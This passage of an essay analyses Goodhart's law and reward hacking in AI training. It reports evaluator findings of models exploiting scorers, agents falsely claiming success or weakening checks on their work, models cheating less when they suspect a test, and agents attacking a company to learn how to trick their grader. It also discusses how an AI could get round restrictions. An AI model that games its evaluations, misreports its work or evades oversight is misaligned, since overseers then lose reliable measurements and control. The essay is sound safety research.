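Across all eight projects, A × X has no correlation with A, so it looks useless as a guide to profit. Among the six that pass the ministry's threshold, the correlation is 0.24. If the ministry raises the threshold to 3, only projects 1 and 2 pass, and the correlation is 1. The consultancy's rule works because of the ministry's selection, and works better as that selection gets stricter.

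The higher threshold protects the ministry here, because project 5 no longer passes. But it works only because no error exceeds 1, so a worthless road can't get a forecast of 3. With larger errors, the consultancy could find worthless projects that pass at any threshold.

In AI training, the developer is in the ministry's position, and the system being trained can be in the consultancy's. The system can game the measure if it has learned which outputs the scorer overrates, even if it has not learned what the developer wants.

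### Why gaming might grow with capability

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton said they thought their models were too weak for adversarial failures. They warned that their curves might break down, possibly suddenly, once models could manipulate a proxy.

A curve could miss such a change. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a model's replies happens to exploit a flaw in the scorer. Picking the best of 100 replies finds such a reply about 1% of the time, and picking the best of 1,000 does so about 10% of the time. A developer could extrapolate from these results, but a model that can work out where the flaw is might exploit it on its first attempt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that reward hacking stops being a collection of local bugs when models can reason about their own evaluation.

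The main objection is that a more capable model can also do the task properly, so it has less need to cheat. As a rough model, suppose that a system cheats only if it can't find an honest solution:

cheating rate = chance that the honest route fails × chance of finding and using an exploit

In an invented example, a weak model can't solve 80% of its tasks honestly and finds an exploit for 10% of those, so it cheats on 8% of all tasks. A better model, with rates of 50% and 60%, cheats on 30%. A very good model, with rates of 10% and 95%, cheats on 9.5%. But if its developers give it harder tasks, 70% of which it can't solve honestly, and its exploit rate stays at 95%, it cheats on about 67%.

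This could explain why the evidence on capability is mixed. Rogero reports that a study by the coding company Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among GPT models. The ImpossibleBench tests found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while SpecBench found less cheating in more capable models. In another benchmark, models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. This last result fits the formula best and suggests that cheating may return whenever people use better models for harder work.

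### What evaluators have found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking. According to Rogero, METR varied the instructions and found cheating in 80% of attempts with the original wording, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 70% with "Please do not reward hack" added, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended. These rates are all multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, and the differences between them may be chance. Still, the high rates make it hard to blame the cheating on a misunderstanding of what people wanted.

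Rogero reports that in Anthropic's November 2025 study, learning to reward hack drastically increased a model's other unwanted behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying them. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research found gaps in it. The study matters for the adversarial view because it connects exploiting a scorer with broader misbehaviour. Besides spoiling one score, a flaw in a scorer may change what kind of model comes out of training.

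By mid-2026, cheating had made some measurements of capability hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. It counted as cheating any attempt to improve the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

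| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, and no statistical correction can determine which is right. Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be false. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The time horizon is a proxy for capability, so the gaming also damaged the measure that people use to judge how capable and dangerous a model is.

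Other results from 2026 also support this view. Rogero cites Cursor's review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, Claude had retrieved a known answer instead of working it out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes METR's August report with Redwood Research about how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to the summary, the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

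The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero describes a study in which the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found that agents often claimed success they hadn't achieved or weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2% of the sessions, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

### Falling rates and what they might mean

Some of the newest models cheat much less in tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models in 25 scenarios. It measured reward hacking in 0.8% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The Albanian news report *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* dates the results to 1 December and says Gray Swan funds the evaluations itself.

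Such rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time. Opus 5.5's rates are therefore roughly 4%, 11% and 30%. Anthropic's models still do comparatively well in all these tests, which is some evidence of real improvement. It also shows that increasing capability doesn't have to bring more cheating.

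But a low cheating rate could mean that a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. peralice took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary coding task with a flawed scorer, Fable 5.2 did cheat, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak scorers about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

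peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added sentence might also have worked as a hint. A model that wants to do what people intend could reasonably conclude that someone who measures behaviour doesn't want shortcuts, just as an employee might ask fewer favours on the day of an audit. A better test would add an equally strong hint about what people want without mentioning any evaluation. If cheating fell just as far, the model would be responding to the request and not to the prospect of a test.

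METR raises the same concern about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that their review didn't change its conclusions.

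A weakness of this argument is that no cheating rate could count as good news if frequent cheating is bad and rare cheating may be worse. METR answers that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems, because tests before a model's release can't show whether a low rate is genuine. Its concern is therefore hard to refute with the data that companies usually publish, which justifies collecting other data but not assuming the worst.

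### Is exploiting a scorer adversarial or extremal?

None of the cheating described above requires a system with separate aims. The boat that drove in circles had no model of its designers or their scoring rule. Training had searched widely for high scores and found a state in which the boat could score highly without doing the intended task, so the failure was extremal. A reward hack by a language model might also be an extremal failure, found by a much stronger search.

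The case for the adversarial label comes from Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, in which the regulator's incentive changes what the agent wants:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M

If the agent had no earlier goal, its only goal is now M. Since M differs from the regulator's goal, G, exploiting the scorer technically counts as adversarial. But by that reasoning, the label applies to almost anything shaped by training. It is more useful to ask whether the system represents the scorer and adjusts to it, or has merely acquired behaviours that happened to score well.

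Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed a test that comes close to answering it. They changed what a model believed its grader wanted and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

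| Point in o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the earlier version and by about 68 in the later one. A fixed habit would have produced similar rates in both columns. The researchers also set the grader against the company's leaders, which ruled out the innocent explanation that the model follows the grader to please its developers.

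They found a similar trend with neutral choices in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Little changed when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders. This makes it less likely that the later model simply absorbs documents more readily.

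The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents may also have had side effects. In the earlier version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they kept mentioning honesty. The results come from versions without safety training, so they can't show how the released o3 would behave.

Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model wants a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. A system with separate aims would follow the grader's wishes too, as long as its score affected what happened to it. Several tests together would do more to separate the explanations:

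| Test | Habits found by strong search | Pursuit of the score | Separate aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system's beliefs about what the scorer rewards | Behaviour stays much the same | Behaviour follows the new belief | Behaviour follows the new belief while scores still matter |
| Add a new kind of flaw, unlike any in training | The system finds it only at the rate expected from chance | The system looks for it and uses it | The system uses it if a high score helps |
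| Convince the system that nobody will score or modify it again | The old exploits continue | Exploits stop, with no clear new direction | The system turns to the same aims across different tasks |

The new flaw must be unlike those in training because training may have reinforced an exploit that the model first found by chance. A model that cheats on its first attempt at a familiar kind of task could be repeating what worked before.

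There is some evidence on the middle row. Rogero reports that agents often look for another way to cheat when developers close one off. This fits pursuit of the score better than a fixed habit, though training could also have taught a general habit of trying alternatives. The bottom row is hard to test convincingly, because a capable system may doubt that nobody is watching. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told about a benchmark, but a wish to help, pursuit of approval or separate aims could each explain this.

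The later o3 version therefore fits the adversarial label, in the sense that it knowingly exploits its scorer. The extremal label fits the boat better. Many reward hacks probably fall between these two cases, because search during training can discover an exploit that a model later learns to look for. None of these results shows a system behaving well so that it can pursue other aims once nobody can correct it.

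The difference affects what developers should do. If search alone produces the exploits, less optimization or a scorer trained on more unusual cases should reduce them. If the system pursues the score, developers should expect it to move from one flaw to the next, and extra training may teach it more about the scorer. If it has separate aims, even a perfect scorer isn't enough.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives one reason why the two dangers may grow together. An adversary can control a few states with extreme proxy values more easily than all the ordinary ones, so optimizing strongly towards extremes makes its work easier. Garrabrant's only suggestion for dealing with a very capable adversary is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that the adversary has no room to add anything, and he stresses that this is not a good plan. Someone who wants to go to Mars could ask for the fastest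 possible trip, hoping that any hidden extra in the plan would slow it down. But the fastest trip would probably require an acceleration that no passenger could survive, which is an extremal failure.

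## Whether today's cases predict failures under stronger optimization

All of these forecasts extrapolate from systems that people could still test. The 2022 reward-model curves describe a fixed proxy under increasing optimization, but developers can replace a reward model whenever they can pay for new labels. Goodhart's Curse concerns a system that searches for the highest proxy value, and researchers disagree about whether training produces such systems.

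### Retraining the reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes an estimate of what replacing the proxy would achieve. It starts from the curve for reinforcement learning against one fixed reward model, R = d(a − b ln d). Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal stages. For each stage they train a new reward model on fresh human judgements of what the language model now writes. Each stage then adds

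(d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k))

and k stages together give

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

The gain over a single run is b × d × ln k. As an example with invented constants, let a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 8, and suppose the proxy score rises by 1.5 per unit of d, reaching 12.

| Reward models used (k) | True score | Shortfall from the proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
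| 8 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

With one reward model, the language model ends up slightly worse than it started, but with eight the downturn disappears. The remaining 4 points are the regressional part, (1.5 − 1) × 8, which is the same in every row because retraining doesn't change a. More generally, k stages move the peak k times as far out and make it k times as high.

The formula can't hold for every k. With 32 reward models it gives a true score of 13.5, which is higher than the proxy score, and the true score keeps growing without limit as k increases. This happens because the fitted curve has an infinite slope at d = 0. The researchers say the curve probably fails close to the starting model, so the estimate must break down once the stages become too short.

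They also make two assumptions that they leave to further research to check. One is that a and b stay the same for every new reward model. Some evidence supports this for a, which barely changed between reward models of different sizes. But b depends on the data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so a developer who split 90,000 comparisons into 45 separate batches would get 45 nearly useless reward models. Adding each batch to the earlier ones would avoid this. New labels also help more than extra training on old ones. Using four times as much data improved the true score substantially, while training on the same data four times left it unchanged.

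The other assumption is that distances add up. Within a single run, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, which makes the assumption plausible. But a new reward model may push the language model in a new direction. If two stages of length 4 moved it in unrelated directions, and these distances combine like perpendicular steps, it would end up about 5.7 from the start rather than 8.

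Even if both assumptions hold, retraining corrects only the gap between the reward model and the people who label its data. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that continual training on human feedback amounts to maximizing people's approval over the long run, so the repeated process can itself become a target. If raters prefer flattery, each new reward model will learn that preference again. OpenAI's GPT-4o update used fresh feedback from real users, and that feedback contributed to the model's flattery. Retraining should therefore delay extremal failures caused by gaps in what the reward model has learned, but it gives little protection against errors that raters make consistently.

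### Whether trained systems pursue the score

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce systems whose goal is high reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward to finishing the task when it can have only one.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those were probably about trash and cans. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious motive to press it. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing at the expense of its interest in trash.

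Turner rejects the objection that selecting for high reward should produce systems that seek it, arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose a system gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours systems that seek reward, the goal or red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't treat that as their main aim.

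There are proofs that some learning algorithms find the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner notes that they require more exploration than a real system would do. A small calculation shows why this matters. In a simple version of the training method he has in mind, the average push towards an action is proportional to

how often the system takes the action × (the action's reward − the average reward)

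Suppose the robot puts trash away half the time for a reward of 1, presses the button once in a million attempts for a reward of 10, and otherwise does nothing. The push towards putting trash away is 0.25, while the push towards the button is about 0.00001, some 26,000 times weaker. At that rate, the robot has only a 1% chance of pressing the button in 10,000 attempts, but it would press it about a thousand times in a billion.

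Turner's argument is therefore strongest when a system rarely finds the button by chance and doesn't think of it. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about reward and AI systems that seek it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He now thinks reward-seeking is somewhat more likely than he did then, partly for this reason, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

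In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without using a model of the world to plan. A chess program that looks ahead and picks the move with the best predicted score, by contrast, is designed to optimize that score. In a reply recorded in *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. If future systems plan more, Turner's 2022 argument will apply to fewer of them.

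The o3 results of Højmark and colleagues count partly against Turner, since the later version of o3 changed its behaviour to suit what it believed its grader wanted. Turner had allowed for something like this. A system that trains on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, uses its knowledge of mazes in only some of them, but thinking about reward could help in all of them. Still, the tests measured whose wishes o3 followed, not whether it would give up a finished task for reward alone, which Turner's definition requires.

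Turner also warns against designs in which a system looks for whatever plan an evaluator will rate highest, because such a system is searching for the evaluator's mistakes, as in Goodhart's Curse. He would rather train a system to have the outcome itself as its goal, so that it has no reason to fool anyone. One objection is that training can also instil the wrong goal. If trainers sometimes reward a picture of a diamond by mistake, the system may come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them just as competently. Turner answers that a goal can be slightly wrong without being disastrous, much as parents can love a child without a perfect definition of love.

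This dispute is more about where the proxy failure occurs than whether it occurs. A system that learned to seek red objects is following a proxy for the reward, which is itself a proxy for the goal. It will fail when seeking red objects doesn't serve the goal, but it won't search for the states in which the reward model is most mistaken. Turner's argument therefore weakens forecasts about what a trained system will seek more than it weakens forecasts about training itself, which still searches for behaviour that scores well.

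### Optimizing less hard

If some systems do pursue a score, developers could limit how hard they pursue it. The best-known proposal is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top share q of a base distribution of plans, for example plans that people might suggest. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. It follows that, for any measure of harm that is never negative,

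expected harm ≤ expected harm of a random base plan / q

Suppose 1 in 10,000 base plans exploits a flaw in the proxy, scores higher than every plan that doesn't, and has a goal value of −100. The other plans follow the basic normal model, with variances of 1.

| Top share (q) | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average goal value of honest plans picked | Average goal value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
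| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.4 | −7.8 |
| 0.01% | 100% | None picked | −100 |

Moderate selection keeps most of the benefit here, but strict selection does far more harm than good. Tightening selection from the top 10% to the top 0.1% doubles the value of the sound plans but makes choosing a flawed plan 100 times as likely.

Critics of mild optimization object that it weakens the effect without removing it. A 0.1% chance of disaster per decision becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent decisions. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution. If the base consists of random action sequences, the top 10% may contain hardly anything useful. For a very ambitious task, most of the plans that score well enough may involve something dangerous, such as building another powerful AI system.

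Defenders can answer that people optimize mildly all the time. Someone helping a friend improve a letter does much better than chance without trying to make it the best letter ever. Real systems also have finite capability, so a method needs to be safe only at the capability levels people use. The objection is strongest where a single bad choice is irreversible, but a small remaining risk may be acceptable where people can undo mistakes.

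### Why few people expect causal failures to dominate

Almost nobody forecasts that causal failures will become the main danger, and Garrabrant supposed that AI systems could easily avoid them. That is reasonable for errors like carrying an umbrella to make it rain, because a system that learns by acting would stop carrying the umbrella when no rain followed.

But a system learns by acting what raises the proxy, which may not raise the goal. The Bing experiment correctly showed that poor results increase queries, so a system rewarded for queries could learn from experience to make the results worse. Experience therefore prevents the umbrella error but not the error of the coach who puts the team in high heels, because heels do increase height, the coach's proxy.

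Causal failures may also look rare because of how researchers label and measure failures. Researchers tend to call a language model's reward hacks extremal or adversarial, even if a hack raised the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. If causal failures look like regressional ones in reward-model experiments, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts, researchers can't count the two separately.

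A widely used system can also change the world it measures. Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a lender charges more interest to borrowers who seem likely to default, and the higher payments then cause more defaults:

default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

The lender fits its first model to old data, from a time when predictions had no effect, and predicts a 6% default rate. The actual rate is 8.4%. The lender retrains on the new data and predicts 8.4%, but the rate rises to 9.4%. After several more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 10%. The model is now accurate, so anyone who judges it only by its accuracy would miss that 4 in every 100 borrowers default because of the predictions.

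Here the lender's goal is few defaults, and the proxy is the model's accuracy. Retraining restores accuracy but hides the rise in defaults. The failure is causal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because the lender's own action changed the relation between proxy and goal. It isn't adversarial, because nobody gamed the model, and it needn't be extremal, because a default rate of 10% could fall within the range of the old data.

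In other cases retraining makes the predictions worse. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers crowd onto it. Suppose the journey takes 50 minutes minus 1.5 times the predicted time. A prediction of 20 minutes would be exactly right. But if the app starts by predicting 22 minutes, the journey takes 17. When the app then predicts 17, the journey takes 24.5, and when it predicts 24.5, the journey takes 13.25, so the error grows with each correction.

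This effect is stronger when more people use the system. A small lender hardly changes its borrowers' finances, but a credit score that every lender uses can determine whether someone can borrow at all. Causal failures of this kind could become more common as AI systems spread, even if the systems model cause and effect perfectly, because a system that correctly models the effects of its predictions avoids harm only if its objective counts that harm. This is a reason to doubt the forecast that causal failures will be unimportant, but it doesn't show how common they will be.

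### Every wrong goal, or one level for all of them

People who make arguments about far stronger optimization often don't say how much optimization they mean. For example, Kovarik and colleagues define the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the claim that almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true.

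In the weak version, every wrong goal is dangerous at some level of optimization, but that level may differ from goal to goal. The uniform version is much stronger, because it requires a single level that is dangerous for every wrong goal.

The best-of-n curve from the 2022 experiment shows the difference, with an ordinary loss in place of extinction. On that curve, the true score is back at its starting level when d = a/b. With a = 1, the number of candidates at that point is:

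| b | d at which the gain is gone | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 24 million |
| 0.125 | 8 | About 10²⁸ |
| 0.01 | 100 | About 10⁴³⁴³ |

Every proxy in this family eventually does harm, as a weak version would require. But no single number of candidates is harmful for all of them, because a better proxy, with a smaller b, can always withstand more candidates. If there were only finitely many proxies, the highest level in the table would be harmful for each of them. But the most robust proxy would set that level, so it would be a poor guide to how soon a typical proxy fails.

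Someone can therefore accept the weak version and still expect no catastrophe, because nobody will ever draw 10⁴³⁴³ candidates. People might also correct the goal in time, or give systems tasks that don't call for unlimited optimization. Deciding between these views requires a quantitative version of the law, which would relate a proxy's quality to how much optimization it can withstand.

Today's cases show how a few proxies behaved at particular levels of optimization. The reward-model experiments show that some proxies turn harmful at levels developers can easily reach, and the GPT-4o update suggests the same for a deployed system. Such cases can refute the claim that a particular proxy is safe, but however many there are, they can't establish what happens with every proxy or at levels nobody has reached.

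The best test of extrapolation, the 2022 curve's correct prediction for 60,000 candidates, also covered a narrow range, since going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%. The comparison of language models included just two sizes, too few to show a trend in how capability affects the downturn.

### Why simple models may not settle the question

Kovarik and colleagues doubt that simple models can provide a proof where experiments can't be run. They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will hit it. One person argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that argument.

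The argument for extinction that they examine has four steps. People can't specify their values perfectly. A system with a wrong goal has reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on those surroundings. And a powerful enough system would get round any restrictions. A model that can test this argument must then meet at least these conditions:

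- The things people care about, such as happiness, can't be basic units of the model. A world in which the system chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of defining them.
- The system must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The system must have at least one way round its restrictions. It might work through other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions, or use effects its designers didn't foresee.

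The last condition is easiest to see in the example of a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper from its own parts, or rub out the chalk.

Kovarik and colleagues add that the modeller must at least have tried to represent the real world accurately. For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to work out the nearly optimal strategy for each goal. Each of the other conditions makes the model more complicated, which makes these strategies harder to work out. The real world meets all the other conditions, but nobody can work out the nearly optimal strategies for it.

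The models behind the current forecasts lack much of what is on this list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about missing attributes treats each attribute as a basic quantity and contains no restrictions to evade. In the reward-model experiments, the language model's answers couldn't change anything except a score. The boat-racing game did contain an effect its designers had not foreseen, but a crash in the game can't represent human extinction. These models may still be informative about smaller failures, which most of them were built to study.

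Experiments with more powerful systems could provide better evidence, but would increase the risk if it is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI. If they are right, the lack of proof that advanced AI is dangerous is only weak evidence that it's safe, and no evidence that it's dangerous. Their doubt applies to one argument about extinction, not to every claim about proxies.

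They also leave open the possibility of dividing the question into parts that simpler models can handle. This would work better for refuting the argument than for confirming it, because all four steps have to hold. If researchers found that restrictions reliably contain even very capable systems, the argument would fail. But even if each step held in its own simple model, the steps might not all hold in the same world.
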